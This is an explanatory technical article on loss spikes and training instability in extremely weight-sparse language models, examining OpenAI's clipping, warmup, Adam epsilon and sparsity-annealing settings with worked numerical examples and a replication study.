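# Loss spikes and training instability in extremely weight-sparse language models

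## How weight-sparse training works and what counts as instability

A weight-sparse language model is a neural network that predicts text and whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are mostly exactly zero. Density is the fraction of weights that are nonzero, sparsity is the fraction that are zero, and L0 is the number of nonzero weights. Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. Mixture-of-experts models are also dense in this sense, although they use only some of their weights on any given token.

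Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to establish what computations happen inside a network, train weight-sparse models because a zero weight amounts to a missing connection. With only a few connections left per neuron, a person can hope to trace how the model produces a given behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code, the sparsest with about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero. The circuits they extracted for simple coding tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar pretraining loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights, using an automated pipeline that found a readable meaning for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that mattered most to the loss, against 0–3% in dense models. Gao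 and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models of comparable capability.

When a weight-sparse model is trained, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, may jump, stall or rise permanently. The type of failure can depend on the density, how fast the density falls during training and how often the set of nonzero weights changes. Direct evidence near a density of 0.001 comes mostly from the OpenAI paper. Other experiments used dense models or densities such as 0.25 or 0.5, so we can only infer what their results imply for extremely sparse models.

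### One masked training step

Each training step uses one batch of text. In the forward pass, the model predicts every next token with its current zeros in place, and the loss is computed from its errors. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Gao and colleagues compute gradients for all weights, including those at zero. The optimizer, AdamW, uses the gradients to update every weight, again including the zeros. Top-k magnitude masking then keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The mask records which entries were kept. In the OpenAI models, every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.

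AdamW is the Adam optimizer plus weight decay, a steady pull of each weight towards zero. Several proposed causes of instability in sparse training turn on details of Adam's formula. For each weight Adam stores two running averages, called its moments: m, of the gradient g, and v, of the squared gradient. At step t,

m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t  and  v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 to 0.999 for β₂. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Bias correction makes up for this:

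m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁ᵗ)  and  v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

The weight θ then changes by

Δθ_t = − α · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε a constant, often as small as 10⁻⁸. AdamW subtracts a further αλθ, λ being the strength of the decay.

On the first step the corrected moments are just g and g², so the weight moves by almost exactly α, whatever the size of its gradient. Later, the step depends on how consistent the gradient is. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* that the gradients of long-trained weights keep changing sign, which makes m̂ smaller than √v̂ and the step smaller than α. The constant ε matters when √v̂ is not much larger than ε. The denominator then stops shrinking along with the gradient, so weights with tiny gradients move very little. The step count t normally starts at the beginning of the run for all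 weights, so in sparse training, bias correction has a negligible effect by the time a weight first becomes nonzero late in the run.

This example uses invented numbers: a matrix of six weights with k = 3 (a density of 0.5), a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.80 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Change from Adam | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
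| After Adam | 0.78 | 0.09 | −0.42 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| After masking | 0.78 | 0.09 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weight b had m̂ = −0.018 and √v̂ = 0.02, a ratio of −0.9, so it moved by +0.09. It overtook e and replaced it in the mask. Two of the six mask entries changed, so the mask churn for this step was one third.

Weight f moved in a useful direction but fell short of the cut, so it returned to zero and starts the next step from there. Under this rule, an inactive weight has to exceed the smallest surviving weight in a single step, and a step is seldom much larger than the learning rate α. The learning rate therefore also limits which inactive weights can become active. The moments of f do persist, because the OpenAI code keeps them for every weight, active or not.

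Matrices in real models are much sparser than this one. Most of the OpenAI experiments used a model width of 2,048. At a density of 0.001, a square matrix of that width would keep about 4,200 of its 4.2 million entries, or about two per row.

### Fixed masks, periodic changes and a new mask at every step

Methods differ in how often the mask can change. With a fixed mask, the active weights are chosen before training and stay the same throughout. *Dynamic Model Pruning with Feedback* (2020) represents the sparse model as the elementwise product of the weights and a mask of zeros and ones. In that notation, a fixed mask is a constant, and training changes only the values of the active weights.

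Dynamic sparse training changes the mask every ΔT steps by removing a fraction r of the active weights and activating the same number elsewhere, which keeps the density constant. Between changes, the run behaves like one with a fixed mask. Xiao and colleagues changed the mask every 100 steps in a LLaMA-type model with 240 million parameters at density 0.25.

The OpenAI procedure chooses a new mask at every step, while lowering the density from 1 to its target over the first half or more of training. Much work on 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero (density 0.5), also chooses a new mask at every step. Implementations treat inactive weights differently. *S-STE* (2024), a study of 2:4 training, keeps a full set of dense weights, so an inactive weight can grow over many steps until the mask includes it. The OpenAI procedure instead resets inactive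 weights to zero at every step. Churn at the same density may therefore differ a good deal between the two methods, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

How often the mask changes also affects how easy it is to find the cause of a failure. Under a fixed mask, mask changes can't be the cause, so the likely causes are the low density itself, the initialization or the optimizer settings. If the mask changes every 100 steps, any spikes caused by the changes should appear soon after them on the loss curve. If the mask is chosen at every step, the timing of a spike doesn't help identify its cause, because the mask may have changed at any step. Separating the effects then requires an extra measurement, such as computing the loss after a step with both the new mask and the old one. *S-STE* reports this comparison for a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, where the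 new mask often gave a higher loss.

### Kinds of instability

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss followed by full or partial recovery. If the loss does not recover, the run has diverged. Whether a rise counts as a spike or divergence depends on how long one waits, so some researchers use numerical rules. One common spike score is the percentage of steps whose loss is more than seven standard deviations from the mean of a trailing window of 1,000 steps.

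*Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, Ant Group, 2025), a report on training mixture-of-experts models of up to 290 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow loss spikes from wide ones. In the team's experience, a sharp, narrow spike has little effect on the finished model, while a wide, prolonged one can hurt both stability and performance. Their training system skips the update when a wide spike first occurs, retries the step later, and lowers the learning rate for that step if the spike returns. The report gives no figures for the harm done by either kind, and it concerns models whose weights are nearly all nonzero. The distinction is still useful for sparse runs, because many narrow spikes may make a run look worse than it is.

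Repeated brief loss spikes can slow training even when the loss recovers from each one. Xiao and colleagues saw this in their runs at density 0.25, where the loss jumped at each mask change and then recovered, a regular pattern called a sawtooth loss.

The remaining kind of instability has no settled name but can be called silent degradation. The loss falls smoothly but ends higher than it should because part of the network has stopped contributing. Gao and colleagues describe something close to this when they report that their procedure leaves many dead neurons, which no longer activate on any input or have lost the connections they need to affect the output. A spike score of zero is no evidence against this loss of capacity, which can be detected only by comparing the run with a better-trained one or by counting dead units directly.

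### Spikes without sparsity

Dense language models also have loss spikes, so a spike in a sparse run may have nothing to do with sparsity. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), in which Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues trained dense models (density 1) with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They raised the peak learning rate well above normal values to reproduce in small models the failures seen in large ones. The models spiked even with the usual safeguards of learning-rate warmup, gradient clipping (scaling down the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit), and a normalization inside attention that removes one known source of spikes.

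With plain AdamW, raising the peak learning rate by about a fifth was enough to ruin models at two sizes. A model with 162 million parameters finished at an evaluation loss of 3.73 with a peak learning rate of 0.175, but at 12.55 with 0.21. A model with 404 million parameters was usable at 0.145 but not at 0.175. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate also influenced which kind of instability appeared.

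Chen and colleagues first looked at fast spikes, which recover. During these spikes, a few tokens had losses above 100, when a typical average is 3 or 4. The researchers excluded tokens from training if their loss was far outside the range of the previous 256 steps. In a 162-million-parameter model with a peak learning rate of 0.15, excluding as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes but made the training loss converge to a worse value. This result comes from a single pair of runs. Skipping whole batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. So the outlier tokens account for most of a spike's height, but the underlying problem is in the weights or the optimizer state.

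Adding learnable scale factors to the spiking models' normalization layers, which had none, worked much better. The fast spikes disappeared in all five pairs of runs, with the random seed and everything else kept the same within each pair. The seed can also determine whether a run spikes. One 162-million-parameter run spiked, while another that differed only in its seed did not.

A slower failure remained even with the scale factors. The loss looked normal for most of training, then rose and did not recover. Chen and colleagues traced this to the output logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token. Because Adam rescales each weight's step separately, the average of these scores drifts. In exact arithmetic the drift is harmless, since probabilities depend only on differences between scores. But in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common in training, neighbouring values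 between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart. Scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73, but if both scores shift by −1,025, they round to the same number and both probabilities become 0.5. In 28-million-parameter models trained with the usual mixed precision, none of five seeds failed at a learning rate of 0.01, two failed at 0.03 and all five failed at 0.1. With the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic, none failed at 0.1.

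The researchers caution that spikes provoked by high learning rates may differ from those in larger models under normal settings. They also trained no sparse models. But the drift mechanism doesn't require dense weights, and sparse runs tend to use high learning rates. Gao and colleagues scale the learning rate by 1/√L0 because sparser models needed larger values. That rule multiplies the learning rate by about 32 as density falls from 1 to 0.001. If a sparse run spikes and a dense run does not, the two may therefore differ in learning rate as well as sparsity, and the learning rate could be the cause.

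To test whether sparsity causes the instability, the dense control should have the same architecture, width, data order, number format, normalization, clipping, optimizer settings and learning rate as the sparse run. It needs several seeds and must run as long as the sparse model did, because some failures appear late. If the dense model also spikes, sparsity is not needed to explain the spike. If the dense model diverges at the sparse model's learning rate, that comparison shows little, and a sweep over learning rates for both models is a better test. Sparsity is implicated if the sparse model becomes unstable at rates where the dense one still trains well. The cause could still be either the low density or the changing mask, and a run at the same density with a fixed mask would help tell them apart.

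## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers: clipping, warmup and Adam settings

Gao and colleagues changed the settings of their sparse runs one at a time. They concluded that stable training depended on gradient clipping and, at higher learning rates, on warmup, a gradual rise of the learning rate at the start of the run. They also set Adam's constant ε to about 0.1 instead of the common 10⁻⁸, which changes how step size depends on gradient size. They published no comparison of a sparse and a dense model at the same learning rate, so their paper doesn't show whether sparsity itself makes training unstable.

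### The models and their dense part

Most experiments used models with 8 layers and a context of 256 tokens. The design is close to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each layer has an attention block that moves information between tokens and an MLP block that processes each token separately. OpenAI generated the Python training text with two of its own models. About 10 billion tokens were simple, repetitive code and 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple code.

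The sparsity constraint applies to biases and token embeddings as well as the weight matrices, so at a density of 0.001, a 2,048-dimensional embedding has about two nonzero values on average. The training code makes an exception to the magnitude rule for neurons and attention channels that would otherwise have fewer than four nonzero weights.

One component, a bigram table, stays fully dense. It adds a score for every possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens commonly follow each other. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The models in the paper's scaling experiments have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, so the table is larger than the smallest model's entire sparse network. The table could also hide a failure, because if the sparse network stopped contributing, the model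 could still predict from the table and the loss would level off well below that of random guessing.

The activations are also mildly sparse. In most places in each layer, the model keeps the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. A small change in a weight can therefore change which activations are kept, in addition to any change in the mask. Gao and colleagues measured how activation sparsity affects loss and circuit size but did not report its effect on stability.

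The settings also varied between experiments, and Gao and colleagues warn that this makes numbers from different plots hard to compare. For example, according to the README of their code release, OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the 118-million-parameter model behind one of the paper's best-known circuits came from an older method that trained for several values of L0 at once. That circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

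### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes or changes one part of a procedure and leaves the rest alone. Gao and colleagues ran their ablations at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, smaller than the 2,048 used in most of their other experiments. For each setting, they trained at a range of learning rates and plotted the resulting cross-entropy loss. The plots don't give the densities, so we can't tell how close these runs came to a density of 0.001.

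| Setting | Baseline | Alternatives | Labels on the loss axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | RMS of 1 | none | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Warmup | first 1% of training | none | 1.175 to 1.35 |
| Longer warmup | first 1% | first 5%, first 10% | 1.15 to 1.35 |
| Learning-rate decay | yes | none | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| β₁ | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.95 | 1.15 to 1.35 |
| β₂ | 0.95 | 0.99, 0.999 | 1.2 to 1.35 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.03, 0.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
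| ε | 0.1 | 1, 0.01, 0.001 | 1.2 to 1.55 |

The last column gives the range of each plot's scale rather than the results of particular runs, so it only roughly indicates how much the losses differ. At a loss of 1.2, the model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 0.30 (in the geometric mean), compared with about 0.22 at a loss of 1.5. If all the plots share the same baseline runs, the baseline never ends much above 1.35, the top label in the warmup plots. Any losses near 1.5 in the clipping plot would then come from runs without clipping.

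None of these plots shows the loss over time, so none shows a spike. A run that spiked and recovered would appear as a single point, perhaps a little higher than it would otherwise have been. The plots don't show outright divergence either. A model that gave all 2,048 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 7.6, far above every scale in the table, and the plots may omit any run that failed so badly. They can show a higher loss at a given learning rate, or a higher minimum loss across all learning rates. The claim that clipping and warmup prevent instability is based on the researchers' own description of their runs.

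OpenAI also released training metrics for its published models, where readers could look for spikes in the main runs. However, the README lists no model trained without clipping or warmup, so the metrics are unlikely to show what those safeguards prevented.

### Clipping the gradient's root-mean-square

The root-mean-square, or RMS, of a gradient g with N entries is its length (the global norm) divided by √N:

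RMS(g) = √((g₁² + … + g_N²) / N) = ‖g‖ / √N

When the gradient's RMS exceeds 1, clipping divides every entry by the RMS, which brings the RMS back to 1 without changing the gradient's direction. Gao and colleagues call this step "essential for ensuring training stability".

Training code for dense language models commonly limits the gradient's global norm to 1, which is much stricter than the RMS limit of 1 that Gao and colleagues use. The global norm equals the RMS times the square root of the number of parameters, so for the largest model they examined by hand, with 475 million parameters, their limit corresponds to a global norm of about 21,800. This assumes that they compute one RMS for the whole gradient rather than one for each matrix. Copying their other settings but clipping to a global norm of 1 would not reproduce their training setup.

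The gradient stays dense, so N includes the weights at zero. If active and inactive weights have gradients of similar size, the inactive ones contribute 99.9% of the sum of squares at a density of 0.001. They would then largely determine when clipping happens and how much it shrinks the updates to the active weights.

The RMS of the gradient must have exceeded the clipping limit of 1 at least occasionally, because removing clipping did harm. Otherwise, runs with and without clipping would have been identical apart from numerical noise. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the gradient exceeded the limit. Rare bursts would explain the result, but so would a gradient that exceeds the limit at nearly every step.

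It may seem odd that Adam needs clipping at all, since it already divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size. The trouble is that one extreme batch can dominate both of Adam's averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weight has had a steady gradient of 0.5, and that one bad batch then produces a gradient of −50. With OpenAI's settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 0.1), the averages change as follows:

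m = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.55

v = 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 2,500 ≈ 125.2, so √v ≈ 11.2

Before the bad batch, each step was 0.83 times the learning rate α. Now the weight moves by about 0.40α in the opposite direction. Even if the gradient returns to 0.5 at once, m stays negative and the weight moves the wrong way for 22 steps in all.

Now suppose the RMS of the whole gradient was 50 on the bad batch. Clipping divides every entry by 50, so this weight's gradient becomes −1. Then m = 0.35 and √v ≈ 0.54, and the weight keeps moving in its original direction, but with a smaller step of about 0.55α.

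In a weight-sparse model, a bad batch might do further damage by changing the mask. An active weight that moves the wrong way for 22 steps may fall below the cutoff, and masking then resets it to zero. Many inactive weights may also receive large updates at the same time and replace useful ones. This follows from the order of operations in the training step, but it remains a hypothesis because Gao and colleagues did not report mask changes with and without clipping.

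The result also doesn't show when in training clipping mattered. The harmful gradients may have come early, while the model was still fairly dense. A simple test would be to switch clipping off only after the density reaches its target. Training a dense control model without clipping would show whether the need for clipping is related to sparsity.

### Warmup while the model is still dense

Most of the experiments warmed up the learning rate over the first 1% of training. Gao and colleagues found this critical for stability at higher learning rates, and it substantially improved the lowest loss across all the learning rates they tried. A run without warmup may therefore have been stable at a low learning rate but still ended with a higher loss than the best run with warmup. Extending the warmup to 5% or 10% of training helped slightly.

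In the baseline, density falls linearly over the first 50% of training. It is still about 0.98 after 1% of training, about 0.90 after 5% and about 0.80 after 10%, so the standard warmup ends before the model is meaningfully sparse. Whatever warmup prevents probably begins in an almost dense network, even if the damage lasts into the sparse part of the run. The result is therefore poor evidence that networks at a density of 0.001 need warmup, and we can't infer from it whether a model that starts out sparse would need more warmup or less.

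Noise in Adam's early averages can hardly be the only reason for warmup here. The averages are based on very few gradients at first, so even a noisy gradient can produce a full-sized step. But with β₂ = 0.95, v, the running average of squared gradients, mainly reflects the last 20 or so steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, warmup would last 100, and by then the first gradient's contribution to v has shrunk to 0.6% of its initial size. If a longer warmup still helps, the network itself is probably easily destabilized by large steps early in training.

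### An epsilon of 0.1

In most uses of Adam, ε only prevents division by zero. At 0.1 it can determine the size of the step. If a weight's gradient has a constant value g, then m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so the size of the step is

α · |g| / (|g| + ε)

The table gives this step as a fraction of the learning rate, for the usual ε and the four values that Gao and colleagues compared.

| ε | \|g\| = 0.001 | \|g\| = 0.01 | \|g\| = 0.1 | \|g\| = 1 |
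|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 (baseline) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

With the usual ε, all four gradients produce the same step. With ε = 0.1, a weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves a tenth as far as one with a gradient of 1. When gradients are far below ε, the step is close to α · g / ε, so Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

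We don't know which part of the table applies to the OpenAI runs, because that depends on how large the gradients were, and the paper gives no typical values. OpenAI's README describes code for running finished models and displaying their circuits, but has only the note "[todo]" where the exact training hyperparameters should be. OpenAI's model card on Hugging Face, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, likewise mentions only "lightweight inference code".

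Suppose first that the gradients had the size for which clipping to a global norm of 1 makes sense. In a model with 100 million parameters, a typical entry would then be around 0.0001, and a weight with a steady gradient of that size would move by about 0.001α per step. Adam would offer little protection against bursts. If the gradient jumped to 1 for a single batch, the step would grow about 300-fold, to 0.31α, whereas with ε = 10⁻⁸ the same jump would not enlarge the step. Clipping at an RMS of 1 would guard only against bursts larger than this.

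But the gradients may have been much larger. For example, code that sums the loss over all tokens in a batch, instead of averaging it, multiplies every gradient by the number of tokens. If typical gradient entries were between 0.1 and 1, an ε of 0.1 would have a moderate effect, and the clipping limit would be close to the normal size of the gradient. The two constants would then fit together more naturally, though this is only a guess. Logging the RMS of the gradient and the median of √v̂ during one run would show whether the gradients are this large.

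A large ε may also influence which weights become active, since an inactive weight returns to zero unless a single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest active weight. Suppose the smallest active weight has a magnitude of 0.3α, and two inactive weights have steady gradients of 0.001 and 0.1. With ε = 10⁻⁸, both move by α and become active. With ε = 0.1, the first moves by only 0.01α and returns to zero, while the second moves by 0.5α and becomes active. The large ε therefore makes it harder for weights with tiny but consistent gradients to become active. This could reduce pointless changes to the mask, but Gao and colleagues did not publish mask churn for different values of ε.

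The effect of ε is also hard to separate from that of the learning rate α. When gradients are very small, multiplying both α and ε by ten leaves the steps almost unchanged, so a poor result for ε = 1 at a given learning rate may only mean that the steps were too small. For the same reason, the learning rates in these plots, whose axes have a label at 0.1, are a poor guide to how far the weights moved. They can't be compared directly with learning rates from experiments that use ε = 10⁻⁸.

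### The other Adam settings

Gao and colleagues compare settings of β₁, β₂ and λ, as they do for ε, but draw no conclusions about stability. We can still get some idea of what to look for from the formulas.

A lower β₂ makes v respond faster when gradients suddenly grow. If a weight's gradients have long been close to zero and it then receives one much larger than ε, the step is α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), regardless of that gradient's exact size. With β₁ = 0.9, this is 0.45α at the baseline β₂ of 0.95, α at 0.99 and 3.2α at 0.999. An isolated outlier can thus move a weight seven times as far at the highest β₂ as at the baseline, which could be enough to bring an inactive weight into the mask after a single batch. When gradients are stable, however, the highest β₂ makes v less noisy, because it averages over about 1,000 steps instead of 20.

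β₁ controls how much of one batch's gradient enters the step. At β₂ = 0.95, the same isolated outlier would cause a step of 0.89α with β₁ = 0.8 and 0.22α with β₁ = 0.95. The higher value gives a smaller first jump, but the bad gradient then stays in the average for longer.

Weight decay affects only the surviving weights, since the others are already zero. At a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, it removes 1% of each surviving weight per step, so a weight that received no gradient would lose half its size in about 70 steps. Decay shrinks all the active weights by the same proportion, which doesn't change their order but does lower the magnitude an inactive weight must reach to replace one of them. Stronger decay could therefore make the mask change more often. Repeating the comparison of λ = 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 and recording the mask as well as the loss would test this.

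### Keeping Adam's moments for the zero weights

Gao and colleagues keep both Adam moments for every weight, so a model with 475 million parameters needs two running averages of 475 million entries each. The benefit is that an inactive weight has an up-to-date gradient history when it becomes active.

In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers tried to save memory by keeping only the most important Adam moment entries. They tried several measures of importance and set the number of entries to various multiples of L0. At a density of 0.001, keeping ten times L0 entries would preserve the moments of 1% of the weights. Optimization became noticeably worse at every reasonable multiple. They publish no figures for this and don't say whether it led to spikes, slower progress or a higher final loss.

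One possible reason comes from Adam's formula. Ignoring ε, an inactive weight with a steady gradient and a full history takes a step of nearly α. Late in training, the same weight with empty moments takes a first step of only 0.45α, because bias correction no longer makes up for the missing history. The weight is then less likely to grow large enough in one step to survive masking. If masking returns it to zero and the code discards its moments each time, every later step is just as small. Pruning the moments could therefore freeze the mask too early, which would make the final model worse rather than cause a spike. Comparing how often the mask changes with full and with pruned moments would test this explanation.

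Gao and colleagues mention other ways to save memory. One is to use plain stochastic gradient descent or signSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient. Another is to combine sparse Adam moments with Adafactor, which stores its averages in compressed form. They report no results for either. Both change the step sizes, so the findings on clipping and ε may not apply.

Finding the exact top k entries of a large matrix is slow, so OpenAI tried an approximate method for the masking step that divides the entries into buckets and selects within each. In some early experiments this made optimization worse, because the buckets happened to line up with the rows of the matrix and imposed an unintended structure on the mask. Otherwise, the models did not seem very sensitive to approximate selection during training, provided that the last few steps used the exact method.

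### A replication on short stories

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes an independent attempt to reproduce the OpenAI results. It mainly examines whether the extracted circuits reflect what the full models compute, and concludes that they often don't. Its training runs are relevant here because they follow the OpenAI procedure almost exactly but use different text and a different model shape.

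The models had two layers and were trained on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. The three sparse models had widths of 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 and densities of 1/64, 1/200 and 1/500, respectively. Each had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. The sparsest was about twice as dense as the sparsest OpenAI models.

The author made several changes to the training:

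- Density fell exponentially instead of linearly, which slightly improved the loss.
- The model also kept only a quarter of the activations in the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output. This too slightly improved the loss.
- Each sparse model trained alongside "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back.

The bridges make the runs harder to compare with ordinary sparse training because they add loss terms that contribute to the gradients of the sparse weights. Larger gradients would trigger a fixed clipping limit more often and reduce the influence of a fixed value of Adam's ε. OpenAI used bridges in only some of its experiments. The replication's author regrets including them but expects models without them to give essentially the same results.

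The post mentions no spikes, stalls or divergence. This is weak evidence that someone outside OpenAI could train at densities down to 0.002 without a problem serious enough to report. But the author was not studying stability, published no loss curves, and might not have thought brief spikes worth mentioning. The post also doesn't describe any runs without clipping or warmup, so it doesn't test those two safeguards again. A related public model, *no_topk*, used the same procedure at density 0.01 with two layers, a width of 3,072 and no activation sparsity. Its model card shows that the run processed 1 billion tokens but gives no loss, so we know only that the activation rule wasn't needed to complete training at that density.

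## How quickly density can fall: annealing in the OpenAI models

A sharp fall in density plausibly makes training unstable. Each weight that goes to zero removes a small part of the model's computation, and if many go at once, the remaining weights can't adjust in time to compensate. Sparsity annealing gives them time to adjust by lowering the density gradually from 1 to the target. Gao and colleagues describe it in an appendix on techniques "used to ensure optimization stability". Their experiments show that annealing improves the final loss, but only if the learning rate rises as the density falls. They published no comparison of loss curves under different annealing schedules, so we don't know whether slower annealing prevents spikes in their models.

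### Linear, cubic and exponential schedules

In most of the OpenAI models, L0 falls linearly over the first 50% of training and then stays at its target. For the largest and sparsest models, the researchers found it beneficial to extend the fall to 80% of training. If p is the fraction of training completed and d_f the target density, the usual schedule is

d(p) = 1 − (1 − d_f) · p / 0.5  for p up to 0.5, and d_f afterwards.

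A linear schedule removes the same number of weights at every step, so the share of remaining weights it removes grows throughout the anneal and rises sharply near the end. Suppose that the density of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix falls from 1 to 0.001 in 10,000 steps. Each step then removes about 419 entries, which is 0.01% of the 4.2 million present at the first step and 9% of the roughly 4,600 left before the last. The last 100 steps remove 91% of the entries left when they begin, and the last 10 steps remove half of the entries left at that point.

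How sharply density fell in the OpenAI runs depends on the number of annealing steps, which the paper doesn't give. With 100,000 steps, the last one would remove only about 1% of the surviving weights. Magnitude masking also removes the smallest weights first, so removing 9% of the surviving weights this way should do less harm than removing a random 9%.

Gao and colleagues credit the idea of annealing to an earlier paper that used a different curve. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, raised the sparsity s according to

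s_t = s_f + (s_i − s_f) · (1 − (t − t₀) / (nΔt))³

where s_i and s_f are the initial and final sparsity, t₀ is the step at which pruning starts, and the mask changes every Δt steps until it has changed n times. Their reasoning was that a network has many redundant connections at first and can lose them quickly, but that pruning should slow down as fewer remain.

A third option is an exponential schedule, which removes the same fraction of the surviving weights at every step. The SimpleStories replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, used this schedule. The table compares the three schedules when density falls from 1 to 0.001 over 10,000 steps, with a small change at every step.

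| Schedule | Share of survivors removed at the first step | Largest share removed in one step | Steps taken to go from 0.002 to 0.001 | Density after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01% | 9% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Cubic | 0.03% | 0.16% | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | 0.07% | 0.07% | 1,000 | 0.03 |

Switching from a linear to a cubic schedule makes the largest relative drop in density at any step more than 50 times smaller without lengthening the anneal, but the model spends much less time at high density. If sharp relative drops cause spikes at a density of 0.001, the shape of the curve may matter more than its length. Gao and colleagues varied only the length in their published ablations.

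### The sharkfin learning rate

Gao and colleagues multiply an ordinary learning-rate schedule, a warmup followed by a decay, by 1/√L0. This factor grows about 32-fold as density falls from 1 to 0.001. The resulting curve, which they call a "sharkfin", rises to a late, steep peak and then slopes down.

The next table shows this curve for the usual 50% anneal and a target density of 0.001, assuming the ordinary schedule falls linearly to zero after warmup.

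| Training completed | Density | Ordinary schedule | Growth of 1/√L0 since the start | Learning rate, relative to the end of warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.51 | 31.6 | 15.8 |
| 75% | 0.001 | 0.25 | 31.6 | 7.9 |

The learning rate hardly changes for most of the anneal, but between 49% and 50% of training it grows 4.5-fold while the model loses about 95% of its remaining weights. If a run spiked at this point, the loss curve alone couldn't show whether the missing weights or the higher learning rate caused it.

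The researchers say that annealing brought no benefit without the 1/√L0 factor. If sharp drops in density were the main problem, a gradual fall should help at an ordinary learning rate too. But the result may also be explained by the learning-rate schedule, which without the factor has to suit both the dense model at the start and the sparse model later. A learning rate high enough for the sparse phase might be far too high for the dense one, so the best compromise could be poor in both phases and cancel any benefit from annealing.

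The factor may also keep the mask from freezing. As k shrinks, the smallest surviving weight tends to be larger, and an inactive weight has to exceed it in a single step to become active. A higher learning rate makes this more likely. Comparing mask churn with and without the factor would show whether this matters, but Gao and colleagues published no such measurements.

Zhu and Gupta had already found that the pruning schedule has to suit the learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate was very small, later training had difficulty repairing the damage from pruning, and if it was too high, pruning could remove weights that had not yet settled. The sharkfin schedule allows large steps for the repair, at the risk of choosing the mask while the weights are still changing a lot.

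Other studies differ on how much the learning rate must change. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned pretrained language models and used higher learning rates at lower densities. As density fell from 0.3 to 0.01, they raised the rate tenfold for LLaMA-2-7B but only twofold for LLaMA-2-13B. The square-root rule would give a factor of 5.5. *The Journey Matters* (2025) searched for good schedules for sparse pretraining and found that the best settings for dense training were also the best for sparse training, or came within 0.01 of the best loss. That result can't be assumed to hold at a density of 0.001, where OpenAI's researchers saw something different.

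### What the schedule experiments compared

The OpenAI ablations of annealing have the same form as those of clipping and warmup, and again the plots don't give the density.

| Part varied | Baseline | Alternatives | Labels on the loss axis | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing itself | over the first 50% of training | none | 1.2 to 1.4 | annealing helps substantially |
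| Length of the anneal | first 50% | first 20%, first 80% | 1.175 to 1.35 | 80% is better for the largest, sparsest models |
| Learning rate | sharkfin | ordinary warmup and decay | 1.2 to 1.35 | annealing needs the sharkfin |
| Embeddings, unembeddings and biases | abrupt fall, caused by a bug | gradual fall | 1.175 to 1.35 | the gradual fall is very slightly worse |

The preference for 80% comes from the researchers' remark about their largest models, which were bigger than those in the plot.

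The length comparison comes closest to a test of annealing speed. In a run of 20,000 steps with a target density of 0.001, the last annealing step would remove about 20% of the surviving weights under the 20% schedule, 9% under the 50% schedule and 6% under the 80% schedule. If the plot shows all the runs, even those with the fastest anneal didn't diverge outright.

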